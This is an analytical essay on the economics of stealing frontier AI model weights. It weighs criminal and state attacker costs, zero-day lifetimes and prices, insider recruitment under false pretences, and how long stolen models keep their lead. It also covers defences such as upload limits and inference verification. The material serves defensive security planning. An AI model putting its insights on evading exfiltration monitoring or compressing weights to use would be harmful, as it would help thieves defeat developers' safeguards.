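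Criminals are at the other end of the range. Herley stresses that access is much easier to get than money. Stolen bank passwords sell for a tiny fraction of the balances they protect, because banks can reverse most transfers. To get money out, a thief needs people who will accept a reversible transfer and send the money on irreversibly, and each of them can be used for only one or two transfers. A criminal with stolen weights would have a comparable problem getting the chips to run the model. He could use the model for his own fraud or hacking, or demand a ransom, possibly a large one, for not publishing it. But making hundreds of millions of dollars from a stolen model is harder than its training cost suggests.

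### Can be attacked and will be attacked

Traditional thinking about computer security assumes one determined attacker who tries every method until something works, so the defender is safe only if she blocks them all. Herley points out that in this model "failure to do everything is equivalent to doing nothing", and nearly every security measure has no value on its own. He adds that hardly anyone believes this when it is stated plainly. People start from the all-or-nothing model, concede that it doesn't always apply, and never work out when it does. Many versions of the impossibility argument have this problem.

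The model fails badly for ordinary internet users. Herley put their number at two billion and observed that they would outnumber even two million criminals by a thousand to one. Most users ignore most security advice, yet most avoid regular harm. Some attacks, such as mass emails, take little more effort against a million people than against a thousand, but most attacks don't work this way. To guess a password from the name of someone's dog, an attacker has to research that person, and would waste most of this work on people who chose a different password or have no money.

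Criminals therefore need a way to pick good targets, which is very hard when good targets are rare. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and a criminal needs one success in every 20 attempts to make a profit. He must find some visible sign that is about 500 times more common among good targets than among everyone else. Usually he can't, so he leaves nearly everyone alone, including many people he could have robbed. Herley concludes that most assets escape because nobody targets them, not because they are impregnable.

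Very little of this protects a frontier AI developer, because there are only a few such companies and everyone knows which they are. Herley argued in the earlier *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* that an attacker who puts effort into each victim needs value that is both visible and very concentrated, and frontier weights are an almost perfect example. He also limited his argument to crime for money and accepted that the traditional model is appropriate where security has to be very high. The safety of careless internet users is therefore not evidence that carelessly guarded weights are safe.

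The profit condition still applies to a single prized target. Herley notes that it stops mattering only if the asset is infinitely valuable or the attack costs nothing. Weights lose value as better models appear, and no serious operation against a well-defended company is free. A criminal group may be able to steal a developer's weights but still find that it can make more money with less work by attacking other victims.

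States also have to choose between targets, but they choose by priority and can easily identify the valuable ones. Even the most capable states have only a handful of top-priority operations, by RAND's definition, and the possible targets include foreign ministries, armed forces and weapons laboratories as well as AI developers. The best model from one of the two or three leading companies would probably be near the top of the list, particularly if it could speed up AI research or military hacking. It is reasonable to infer that a state able to steal such a model will try. That inference is much weaker for a model that is a year old or only slightly better than what anyone can download.

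### Tools a state has already paid for

The calculation so far may overstate what theft costs a state. Analysts often judge a system's security by what it would cost to break in from scratch. In RAND's example, they might say that a flaw giving control of the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. RAND warns that such estimates are misleading for intelligence services, because a state that already has the staff, infrastructure and flaws pays much less for one more operation than the full cost of building them, and can reuse its tools many times.

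The scale of these programmes supports the warning. RAND cites a newspaper report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and an American military budget of at least $3.7 billion for such operations in 2020. It also cites testimony from the FBI director implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers. States maintain organisations like these whether or not they attack an AI company. Even sending a spy to apply for a job there may cost little extra, because a state can train candidates years before choosing a target, and many employers look for the same qualifications.

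In the example above, hardening raised the cost of an operation to 60, which deterred a thief who valued the weights at 500. Suppose that 54 of the 60 pays for tools that a state already owns. The state's marginal cost is then 6, and its expected cost, including exposure, is 66. Its expected gain is still 100, so theft is worthwhile again. A developer that used the full cost of 60 would wrongly believe itself safe from this state.

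But a tool that a state has already paid for may still be expensive to use, because using it can stop it from working again. RAND acknowledges that each use of a widely applicable software flaw risks losing it for other operations. Suppose the flaw is worth 150 to the state elsewhere, and the theft has a 30 per cent chance of revealing it. This adds 45 to the marginal cost and brings the expected cost to 111, so theft is no longer worthwhile. Skilled staff and well-placed agents are also scarce, since they can't work on two operations at once and may be useless after discovery.

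How much this helps depends on how many flaws the state has. RAND expects capable attackers to have several unreported flaws at any time, and losing one of twelve similar flaws hurts much less than losing the only one. Using a flaw therefore costs a top state something, but probably much less than the prices defenders quote.

A developer can also affect how much of the attacker's earlier investment is useful. An attacker can use a flaw in widely used software in hundreds of operations, so its cost per operation is small. If the developer removes most general-purpose software from around the weights and leaves a small, specialised interface, the attacker has to do new research that is useful only against this target. Herley describes a similar effect from a common defence that loads programs at unpredictable places in memory, so that attacks that would otherwise work everywhere need separate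 effort for each victim. Against a state with a large stock of tools, this kind of defence helps more than another commercial product that the state has probably already learned to beat.

### The cheapest route

A more serious problem for the cost-raising argument is that attackers can choose the cheapest route. Suppose it costs 40 to steal a model by digital intrusion and 20 to steal it by bribing an insider. If the developer improves its software enough to raise the cost of intrusion to 100, theft still costs 20, because the attacker was going to bribe someone anyway. The developer may have spent heavily without gaining any protection against this attacker.

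Attackers do switch in this way. When British banks began requiring a PIN instead of a signature, fraud in shops fell, as the banks had expected. But criminals took cloned cards to cash machines abroad that lacked the new protection, and fraud in purchases made without the physical card rose sharply. Böhme and Moore (2010) report that the banks had not foreseen how quickly the fraud would shift.

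Bribery may also be cheaper and safer than developers assume. RAND notes that the recruiter can pretend to be anyone, so a foreign agent may not have to persuade a loyal employee to betray the company. The agent might pose as a campaigner for a slowdown to an employee who thinks AI is moving too fast, or as a transparency advocate to one who wants more openness. Some people who help may not realise they are doing anything wrong. Employees who report the approach can describe only the false identity, so the state's risk of exposure stays low.

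This is a real objection to unbalanced security, but not to security in general. The costs in the table below are invented, and both are equally hard for the developer to raise.

| Where the developer puts its effort | Digital intrusion | Bribing an insider | Cost of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 60 on digital defences | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 on insiders | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 20 on digital defences, 40 on insiders | 60 | 60 | 60 |

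Theft did not become more expensive when the developer put all its effort into software, but the cost triples if the developer divides the same effort properly. Putting even a third of that effort into the weakest route doubles the cost.

Progress gets harder once the routes are equally costly to attack, because the developer then has to improve all of them together. If RAND's nine categories of attack were all at the same level, raising the cost of theft by 10 units would take 90 units of effort. This is partly why the higher security levels are so demanding.

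Some measures avoid this problem because they affect several paths at once. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) describes the chance of a breach as an "OR-of-ANDs", meaning that an attacker needs only one path to work but must complete every step on it. If there are three independent paths, each with three steps, and the attacker has a 50 per cent chance at each step, any one path works 12.5 per cent of the time and at least one works about 33 per cent of the time. Adding another 50 per cent step to one path lowers the total only to 28 per cent. Adding one such step that all three paths share halves the total to 16.5 per cent.

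Some defenses work against several ways of stealing weights. A hacker and a bribed engineer both have to get a very large file out of the building, so a limit on outgoing data hinders both. A rule that two people must approve any access to the weights stops an engineer acting alone, and also a hacker who has stolen one employee's password. An attacker can still avoid the data limit by carrying off a disk, or train an imitation on the model's outputs without touching the file. Even so, these measures are a better use of effort than strengthening the defenses on one route that the attacker can easily avoid.

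A developer also does not have to close every route to deter an attacker. Böhme and Moore modelled a defender with 25 possible routes of attack and an attacker who takes the cheapest one left open if it is profitable. In their example, the cheapest attack costs the attacker $15,000, each further one is expected to cost $1,000 more, and a successful attack costs the defender $25,000. If the defender knows all the costs, the best choice is to block 11 routes, which stops the attacks completely because the other 14 cost too much to be worth using.

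In practice, defenders don't know which route is cheapest for an attacker, which makes their position considerably worse. When Böhme and Moore modelled a very uncertain defender who could invest only once, the best choice was to buy no protection and suffer an attack in every round. When the defender could respond to each attack by blocking the route it had used, the best choice at the same level of uncertainty was to block seven routes in advance, and attacks occurred in about 16 per cent of rounds. A defender who can learn from attacks therefore has much less reason to go without protection.

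Banks can learn this way because each fraudulent payment is a small loss that they eventually notice. An AI developer cannot rely on thefts to reveal the weakest route, since it may never discover a theft and cannot get the weights back. It has to learn from failed attempts and from people it hires to attack its systems. RAND's SL3 requirements include a well-funded, elite outside team that tests insider threats as well as software. Such a team can find the route that costs 20 before a real attacker does, although it may miss methods that only intelligence services have.

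The cheapest route also differs between attackers. Bribing an engineer might cost 20 for a state with experienced recruiters, but 200 for a criminal group on another continent that has never recruited anyone. If the developer raises the cost of digital intrusion from 40 to 100, the state can still steal the weights for 20, but the criminals' cheapest route rises from 40 to 100.

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not cover sophisticated insiders, and this exclusion matters more than it first appears. The standard may make theft much harder for criminals who have to break in from outside. For a state that can recruit an insider, how much harder theft becomes depends mostly on the controls that also restrict employees, such as the bandwidth limits and two-person approval.

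## What a state gives up when it mounts an operation

Even a state that already owns its hacking tools gives up whatever else it could have done with the staff, software flaws, access to networks and agents it uses to steal weights. It gives up more when these resources are scarce.

### Operations

RAND's definitions also include rough estimates of what each grade of operation requires. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a newer RAND study about protecting research secrets, reprints them. A leading state can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, each comparable to 100 experienced people working for a year with a budget of up to $10 million. It can mount only a handful of OC5 operations, each comparable to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion, using skills years ahead of anything public.

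The 231 American cyber operations that RAND cites for 2011 come from an intelligence budget that Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency (NSA) contractor, leaked in 2013. Nearly three-quarters of them were against top-priority targets, according to *Documents offer glimpse of U.S. cyber black ops*, a Washington Post report carried by the Daily Herald. The 231 were offensive operations, which US agencies define as those meant to manipulate, disrupt or destroy data or computers. The agencies classify spying separately, so the figure doesn't show how many thefts a top agency can attempt.

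The same budget describes a $652 million programme called GENIE, which hid software implants in foreign computers and network equipment. In 2011 it had active implants in 68,975 machines, but its 1,870 staff made full use of only 8,448 of them, or about one in eight. The NSA had too few people to use the rest fully. It planned to relieve the shortage with an automated system that could manage millions of implants. AI agents may relieve it further, so this ratio is probably out of date.

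Suppose an intelligence service can mount five top-priority operations a year. If each attempt on an AI developer has a 50 per cent chance of success, the service needs two attempts on average to succeed, or about five months of its capacity. If the chance is 10 per cent, it needs ten attempts on average, or two years of its capacity.

A sensible service would give up its least valuable operation first. Suppose the five operations it would otherwise mount each year are worth 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20. One attempt on the weights displaces the operation worth 20, a second also displaces the one worth 40, and five attempts displace all five, worth 300 in total. With a 10 per cent chance of success, these invented numbers give the following averages.

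| Attempts on the weights each year | Value given up each year | Time to get one copy | Value given up for one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 years | 200 |
| 2 | 60 | 5 years | 300 |
| 3 | 120 | 3 years 4 months | 400 |
| 5 | 300 | 2 years | 600 |

The state can get the weights quickly or give up little to get them, but it can't do both. The choice would be much easier if weaker security at the developer gave each attempt a 50 per cent chance of success. The state could then use every operation, get a copy in about five months and give up only 120.

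These averages rest on the unrealistic assumption that attempts are independent. A failed attempt can raise the odds of the next one if the attacker learns how the network is laid out, or lower them if the developer notices and closes the route. The state is also unsure how good the defences are, and learns something about them from each failure.

Suppose a state thinks a developer's defences are equally likely to be weak, in which case each attempt has a 90 per cent chance of success, or strong, in which case each has a 10 per cent chance. Its first attempt has a 50 per cent chance of success. If that fails, the defences are probably strong, and the second attempt has only an 18 per cent chance. On average the state needs 5.6 attempts to succeed, compared with two if every attempt had an independent 50 per cent chance. It may also reasonably give up after a few failures. With a fixed success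 rate, it would have no reason to stop while the weights kept their value, because each attempt would be as promising as the first.

### Secret flaws

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) has the best historical data on how long zero-days stay secret. It uses records of more than 200 exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) from a research group it calls BUSBY, covering 2002 to 2016. On average, an exploit lasted 6.9 years after the group discovered the flaw. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

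Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of a given stockpile in a typical year. Exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, which implies a higher loss of about 13 per cent a year if the risk was constant. Together, these figures suggest that an unused flaw had roughly an 87 to 94 per cent chance of lasting another year. Exploits that the group bought from others lasted only 1.4 years on average.

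A lost exploit was also fairly easy to replace. Researchers took a median of 22 days to turn a usable flaw into a working exploit, not counting the time spent finding the flaw. Ablon and Bogart thought that a few spare exploits might be enough for most purposes, and that any serious attacker could get an affordable zero-day for almost any target.

Their data comes from one group and ends in March 2016, so it may be a poor guide to flaws today. A 2026 commentary in IT Brief UK predicts that AI will shorten the useful life of secret flaws by making others more likely to find them. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) describes an AI-assisted exploit that took six days to build.

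*Look What You Made Us Patch*, by Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues at Google (2026), counts 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. These are only the ones that somebody caught. Google could attribute 42 of the 90. It linked 15 to state espionage groups in several countries and 18 to companies that sell surveillance tools, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026). Attackers lose dozens of zero-days a year once they are caught and keep finding more, so losing one is unlikely to cripple a top intelligence service.

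Prices are harder to establish because brokers advertise much higher prices than they are known to have paid. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) classes the most famous figures as offers only, including $20 million from the Russian broker Operation Zero and $2.5 million from its competitor Zerodium. It also lists reported sales, including $900,000 paid to the firm Azimuth for a way into the iPhone of one of the San Bernardino attackers.

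A recent criminal case gives some firmer numbers. Peter Williams, a manager at the American hacking-tool contractor Trenchant, stole at least eight exploit components between April 2022 and August 2025 and sold them to a Russian broker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, his contracts with the broker were worth up to $4 million, and he received $1.3 million. Bloomberg Government's *Hacking Firm Boss Pleads Guilty to Stealing, Selling Secrets* (2025) values the stolen secrets at $35 million. Stolen components probably sell at a discount, so his sale prices are a poor guide to what a state would pay a legitimate supplier.

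Prices are confusing partly because buyers can be paying for different things. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) distinguishes a flaw, a working exploit, a chain of exploits, and lasting access to a target, each with its own price. A government pays for lasting access, which includes keeping that access working as the target updates its software.

Stealing a frontier model saves a thief at least hundreds of millions of dollars, according to 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, which is far more than even the advertised prices of exploits. The price of an exploit won't deter a state that badly wants a model. The state may hesitate only if it needs that exploit for something else.

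### Using an asset now or keeping it

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modelled how a state should decide when to use something that may work only once. They call it a resource. It can be a single zero-day, a combination of several, or an insider at the target. The decision depends on three things:

- Stealth (*S*) is the chance that the resource will still work next year if the state uses it now.
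- Persistence (*P*) is the chance that it will still work next year if the state leaves it alone.
- The stakes are what the state would gain by using it now. The state knows today's stakes, but only the odds of various stakes in future.

The best policy is to set a threshold and use the resource whenever the stakes reach it. Let *u* be the chance that they do so in a given year and *G* the average gain when they do. A discount factor *w* makes later gains count for less. The long-run value of the resource, *R*, is then

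*R* = *u*(*G* + *wSR*) + (1 − *u*)*wPR*

The first part covers years when the state uses the resource, makes its gain, and may still have the resource afterwards. The second covers years when it waits. Solving for *R* gives

*R* = *uG* / [1 − *wP* + *uw*(*P* − *S*)]

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this by setting each year's stakes with the roll of a die, so every value from 1 to 6 is equally likely. With *w* = 0.9, *P* = 0.8 and *S* = 0.4, the resource is worth most, 5.77, if the state uses it whenever the stakes are at least 3. If stealth (*S*) rises to 0.8, the resource is no more likely to be lost when used than when held back, so the state should use it every year.

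They argue that the stakes in international affairs are much more uneven, with a few events mattering far more than the rest. If the six possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the state should wait until the stakes are at least 8, which means it uses the resource in half of all years instead of two-thirds.

The equation also gives a rule for a single decision. Using the resource now is worthwhile if the gain is at least *w*(*P* − *S*)*R*, the extra chance of losing it multiplied by its discounted value. This is the expected loss from burned access, which is access an attacker can no longer use because the defender has found it.

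Suppose a state has a zero-day worth $150 million to it in other operations, and *w* and *P* are both 0.9. If an AI developer monitors its systems badly, stealth might be 0.8, and using the zero-day to steal weights would cost the state about $14 million. If the developer monitors them well, stealth might be 0.3, and the cost would be $81 million. A theft expected to gain the state $50 million after all other costs would be worthwhile in the first case but not in the second.

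The prospect of detection can deter a state from stealing weights even if detection would come too late to stop the theft, provided the defender would find out how the thief got in. The state could then lose the ability to use that method again. Axelrod and Iliev note that a resource, such as an exploit, is usually less likely to remain usable after it is used against a well-protected target than after it is used against a poorly protected one. A developer therefore has a reason to invest in monitoring and investigation even if it expects a top state to get past its other defences.

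The effect is much weaker if the state has similar flaws in reserve. If this flaw adds only $15 million to the value of the others, the cost of using it against the well-monitored developer falls to about $8 million. A state that buys its exploits has less to lose by using them, since Ablon and Bogart's figure for bought exploits implies a persistence of only about 0.5. Also, an exposed flaw does not become useless immediately. Axelrod and Iliev cite a study in which about 30 per cent of disclosed flaws still had no patch after a month, and some targets are slow to install available patches.

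Axelrod and Iliev's model predicts that a state with a rare, long-lasting way into a developer will save it for an unusually valuable AI model. A quiet period is therefore poor evidence of security, and they warn defenders against judging their vulnerability by what happens when the stakes are low. No theft by a state has been confirmed, but that may be only because a state is still waiting.

A developer can shorten the time a flaw stays usable by updating and rearranging its systems often. This makes an attacker's stock of flaws less valuable, but it also gives the attacker a reason to use them sooner. Stuxnet, a worm reportedly from the United States and Israel that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, fits this pattern. It relied on four zero-days, and a patch for any one of them might have disabled it, so the attackers used it promptly. The worm went undetected for 17 months and probably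 delayed Iran's programme by about six months. Its makers were willing to use four zero-days on one target because they considered the stakes so high.

States do not always choose so carefully. In 2010 China cut off exports of rare-earth materials, which electronics manufacturers need, while Japan was holding the captain of a Chinese fishing boat. Japan released him within three days, but it and other countries then invested in new sources of supply, so China could not make the same threat again. Axelrod and Iliev thought China should have saved the cutoff for a more serious dispute. A state could be just as impatient with a zero-day, so a developer should not count on an attacker's restraint.

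### Footholds and agents

A zero-day is rarely enough to steal a frontier model. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes how a top state could spend several years trying different routes at once, with hackers attacking the network while other teams recruit employees and tamper with hardware.

The state can lose all of these assets, and losing one may expose others. An investigator who finds a malicious program can look for the same program elsewhere, trace how it got in, and question the employee whose account installed it. One mistake can therefore lose the state more than the tool that gave the operation away.

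Some footholds are worth far more than others. The NSA would hardly have noticed losing a random one of its 68,975 implanted machines. A foothold near a frontier developer's weights is harder to replace, because it may take years to establish and an implant in a foreign telephone exchange is no substitute. It can also provide a continuing supply of research secrets and a look at each new model.

A state with a foothold in a developer's network may prefer not to copy the weights. Reading a few documents attracts little attention, but copying terabytes under a limit on outgoing data takes days, and the state could be discovered on any of them. Discovery could end the access it would use to learn about later models, so it has to decide whether this model is worth that risk. It is more likely to go ahead if it expects to lose the foothold soon anyway.

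Human agents are harder to replace than software, because the state has to find someone with the right access, win them over and keep them hidden. Axelrod and Iliev compare the timing problem to deciding when to use a double agent. Waiting for an important occasion may be worthwhile, but the enemy may find the agent first.

Williams sold his employer's secrets to the broker for more than three years, which gives some idea of how long an insider can last. According to the public record, he did it for money, and nothing in it shows that any state recruited him. The supply ended when investigators caught him, and a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. An arrest like this can also shorten the time that any other agents in the company last, because it gives the employer a reason to check everyone with similar access.

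### What happens to a state that is caught

Besides losing access, a state that is caught may face the penalties that make up *L* in the rule for when theft is worthwhile. In several well-known cases, the state carried on despite these penalties.

Stuxnet became public in 2010 after its code escaped from the Iranian plant. The disclosure alerted operators of industrial equipment everywhere and set a precedent for sabotage by computer. Shortly afterwards, according to Axelrod and Iliev, Iran launched a wave of attacks on Saudi Arabia and the United States. One reached 30,000 workstations at the oil company Saudi Aramco, although it missed the critical systems and the company cleaned up within four days. Yet The Hindu took Washington's 231 operations in 2011 as a sign that President Obama "was not deterred" by the disclosure.

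Chinese spying has caused more persistent diplomatic trouble. American companies and officials had exposed so much of it by 2013 that Tom Donilon, Obama's national security adviser, called resolving the issue "key to the future" of relations between the two countries. China denied responsibility. The security firm CrowdStrike found that China-related activity rose by 150 per cent in 2024, according to The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority*. By then, Chinese operations had breached Microsoft, the State Department and American telephone companies.

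After the telephone breach, US officials recommended that Americans switch to encrypted messaging. If enough people do, China will lose some of what it gained by breaking in. This kind of loss, which follows from being discovered, may matter more to an intelligence service than an official protest.

In the Williams case, most of the punishment fell on people outside government. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reports that the US Treasury sanctioned the broker Operation Zero, its owner, and several associates and related firms on the day Williams was sentenced. The broker's clients include the Russian government, which could presumably find other suppliers. The case is weak evidence of what a state loses when an operation is exposed, because the Russian government bought from a middleman and did not visibly run the operation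 itself.

These few cases suggest that *L* is small for a top state. In the previous section's example, a state with its own tools expected to gain 100 from a theft and lose 111, of which 60 came from exposure. Without that 60, the expected loss is 51, and the theft is worthwhile.

The argument that security makes a state give up more to steal a model should therefore not depend much on fear of punishment, at least for the strongest states. A smaller country that relies on American trade or weapons has more to lose. The United States might also react much more strongly to the theft of a model it considered vital than it has to ordinary spying, but no confirmed case shows how it would respond.

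### A state that will spend whatever it takes

AI Frontiers considers a hypothetical American government project, on the scale of the Manhattan Project, to develop extremely powerful AI. It argues that "nearly any effort would be justified" for a rival to infiltrate the project and steal its research. If the weights are that valuable, the rival will accept any number of exposed vulnerabilities, lost agents and neglected targets.

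A state's willingness to spend without limit is a good objection to relying on deterrence, but its means are still limited. It cannot quickly hire 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of the public state of the art, or buy infrastructure that took decades to build. In the short run, it can make more attempts to steal the weights only by taking people and tools away from other work.

In the earlier example, a state that puts all five of its top operations into the theft, with a 10 per cent chance each time, needs two years on average and gives up 600 in other intelligence. Foreign ministries, armed forces and weapons laboratories are safer from it during those years, but only because the state wants the weights more, so this may be only a small consolation to their governments. If the theft succeeds, the developer's country may lose more than the spared targets gained.

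But the sacrifice matters when comparing theft with open release, because a release would let the state keep all five operations for other targets. If the state values the weights very highly, it is more likely to steal them, which weakens the case for withholding them. However, it would also give up more to steal them, so a release would spare it a larger sacrifice, which strengthens the case.

Few models are worth this kind of effort. Several companies release frontier models, often more than one a year, and a state that can mount only a handful of top operations cannot try to steal them all. It has to guess which model will matter most, sometimes before the model exists, because recruiting an agent or planting hardware can take years. If it guesses wrong, it will have used its best people and lost some of its best access for a model that a rival company soon surpasses.

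## What delay is worth

An intelligence service that keeps trying may eventually get a developer's weights, but AI models go out of date quickly. If the theft takes long enough, the thief ends up with a model no better than one anybody can download.

### The head-start rule

Suppose a new closed model is *T* months ahead of what is freely available, so that an equally good open model will appear *T* months after it. If a thief gets the weights after a delay of *d* months, then

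head start = *T* − *d*, or zero if *d* is larger than *T*

If freely available models are six months behind a developer's best model, a thief who copies its weights on the first day gets a six-month head start. Delaying the theft by three months halves that head start, and a six-month delay removes it, because an equally good model is by then freely available.

A delay can reduce the value of stolen weights by a larger fraction than it reduces the thief's lead over open models. Suppose the stolen model's advantage shrinks steadily from the first day to zero as open models improve. The fraction of the value left after a delay is then the square of the fraction of the lead that remains. If the lead is six months, a three-month delay leaves the thief with a quarter of the original value.

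On the other hand, a thief's gains from the head start can outlast it. A state that uses a stolen model for three months to break into foreign networks may keep that access for years. Even a short head start is worth a lot for this kind of use, and the rule understates what the thief gains.

The rule also assumes that the thief's best alternative is a free model. A state gains less from stealing if its own companies have a model better than the free ones.

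### How long the lead is

The most recent estimate of how far open models trail closed ones dates from 3 December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how much earlier a publicly available closed model had reached each major open model's score on an index of general ability. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached its score 93 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind the first closed model to reach its score.

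This lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. The figure that matters to a thief is the lag when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, which was only 64 days. By this measure, a thief who stole Fable 5.1 on its release day would have had a 64-day head start, which a ten-week delay would have eliminated. No open model has yet matched the newer Fable 5.2, so nobody knows how long its lead will last.

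Other measures of general ability give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months since January 2026, up from about three in its October 2025 estimate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

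The highest estimates come from tests that developers cannot see in advance. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. In May 2026, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, used some private tests when it placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. Open models may look better on public tests because their developers have trained them on similar questions.

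The lag also depends on the ability being tested. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that in July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 in a test of front-end coding, which unsettled American officials and executives who had taken comfort in estimates of a six- to twelve-month lag. But in hacking, the best open model in October was still six to seven months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute had found a gap of four to seven months in August.

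A reasonable estimate for late 2026 is a lead of about three months in general ability and six or seven months in hacking. The longer lead matters more for weight security because a state would want a stolen model largely for abilities like hacking. The table applies the rule to both leads and to a hypothetical unreleased model with a one-year lead.

| Lead over free models | Copied at once | After 1 month | After 3 months | After 6 months |
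|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (general ability) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 6.5 months (hacking) | 6.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 12 months (unreleased model) | 12 | 11 | 9 | 6 |

### How defences buy time

Every failed attempt takes time. The intelligence service from the earlier example can mount five top-priority operations a year, or one every 2.4 months. If it starts on the day a model is released and the lead is six months, it can finish two operations before an equally good model is freely available.

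If each attempt has a 50 per cent chance of success, the service has a 75 per cent probability of getting the weights in time, and its average head start, counting failures as zero, is 2.1 months. If better security cuts the chance per attempt to 10 per cent, the probability falls to 19 per cent and the average head start to about two weeks. If the developer had published the weights, the state would have had them for all six months. A state that prepares before the release will do better than these estimates, but the gap between two weeks and six months is large.

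A thief who breaks in still has to get a very large file out. Companies mostly keep the size of their closed models secret, but Kimi K3 gives some idea. According to Tunguz (2026), it has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. At one byte each, they take up 2,800 gigabytes. If the developer lets no more than 100 gigabytes a day leave its network, copying the file out takes at least 28 days.

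Those 28 days use up almost a third of a three-month lead, and they also give the developer time to notice the transfer. If the developer has a 5 per cent chance of spotting it on any given day, the thief has a 0.95²⁸, or about 24 per cent, chance of finishing unnoticed. With no limit and a one-day transfer, that chance would be 95 per cent. Most of the value of such a limit therefore comes from the chance to catch the thief, and a developer that never checks its outgoing traffic gains only the delay.

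Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025 and called them preliminary. It expected to lower them until a thief already inside its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being noticed. It also found that setting the limits forced it to learn how data was leaving its network, which helped it detect other problems.

The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about whether such limits are useful or ruinous, perhaps partly because they were thinking of different machines. A computer that stores a model for research has little reason to send out large amounts of data, so a strict limit would do little harm. Servers that answer customers may have to send out hundreds of gigabytes a day, and a limit of 100 would cut off paying users.

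*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, an early case for such limits, argues that they might work even on the servers that send output to customers. Text takes up little space, so all the output a company sends from its best model may be roughly the same size as the model itself. The author guessed that limits had a 25 per cent chance of cheaply ruling out theft over the network, and a 60 per cent chance of at least being a useful line of defence. A later comment on the post calls the idea somewhat less compelling because OpenAI's models seemed to be getting smaller. Kimi K3's size suggests that not every leading model is shrinking.

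A developer can also check whether outgoing answers are what its model would have produced. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) estimated that such checks could increase the time needed to covertly steal a one-terabyte model through customer traffic from about one day to more than 200. They tested the method on models of at most 30 billion parameters, about a hundredth the size of Kimi K3, so its performance on a frontier model is less certain. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tests a related method and concludes that it could slow bulk theft enough but cannot stop small secrets from leaking.

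Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that a thief can compress the weights before taking them, which shortens the delay. The 28 days are therefore an upper estimate, and a developer that sets its limit by the size of the original file will overestimate the delay.

### What defenders can do with the time

Rinberg and colleagues distinguish three speeds of theft. If the theft is almost instant, nobody has time to intervene. If it takes days or weeks, the developer's security staff may detect it and cut it off, leaving the thief with an incomplete file. If it takes months or years, the stolen model may be worthless by the time the thief has all of it. So a defence that slows a theft from hours to weeks is useful even if the delay is only a small part of the lead.

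When the danger comes from a model's absolute abilities, delaying its theft helps only if defenders use the time. A model that can find flaws in a power grid's software is just as good at finding them a year later, and by then open models can do it too, so the flaws need to be fixed in the meantime. By contrast, a company that wants to stay ahead of a rival benefits from delay automatically, because the stolen model falls behind while the thief is still trying to get it.

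Software makers who get access to the closed model first can use it to find the flaws that an attacker's copy would find, and repair them before such a copy exists. This takes longer than writing the repair, because users also have to install it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment from October 2026 on security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet shipped to users. The open model GLM 5.3 turned the fixes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A head start of several months is enough to repair a browser, but some of it is wasted if the fixes become public before they reach users.

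Biological dangers are harder to prepare for in the time available. Health authorities could use a few months to improve disease surveillance or stockpile protective equipment, but a new treatment may take years, as Andrea Miotti pointed out in reply to Zuckerberg. A delay of three to seven months is therefore a modest benefit against such a danger, and the number of people who eventually get the model matters more.

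The developer can also use the time to build its next model. Fable 5.1 had scored 337 on Raschka's index by early September, and Fable 5.2 led with 368 three months later. A state that spent those three months stealing Fable 5.1 would have got a model one generation behind the developer's latest and level with Kimi.

### One theft and continuing access

All this assumes that the thief steals only one model. A company that publishes a model's weights can never take them back, but it can keep the next generation closed. A thief who has copied one model and then lost access is in a similar position to someone who downloaded a published one, and has to break in again to get its successor.

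A thief with a lasting foothold in the developer's network gets every new model. Suppose a company finishes a model every three months, each has a six-month lead over free models, and a copy takes one month to steal. A thief who steals only once is ahead of free models for five months. After the first month, a thief with a foothold always has a copy that is one to four months old, which is at least two months ahead of any free model. Over two years, that thief is ahead for 23 months.

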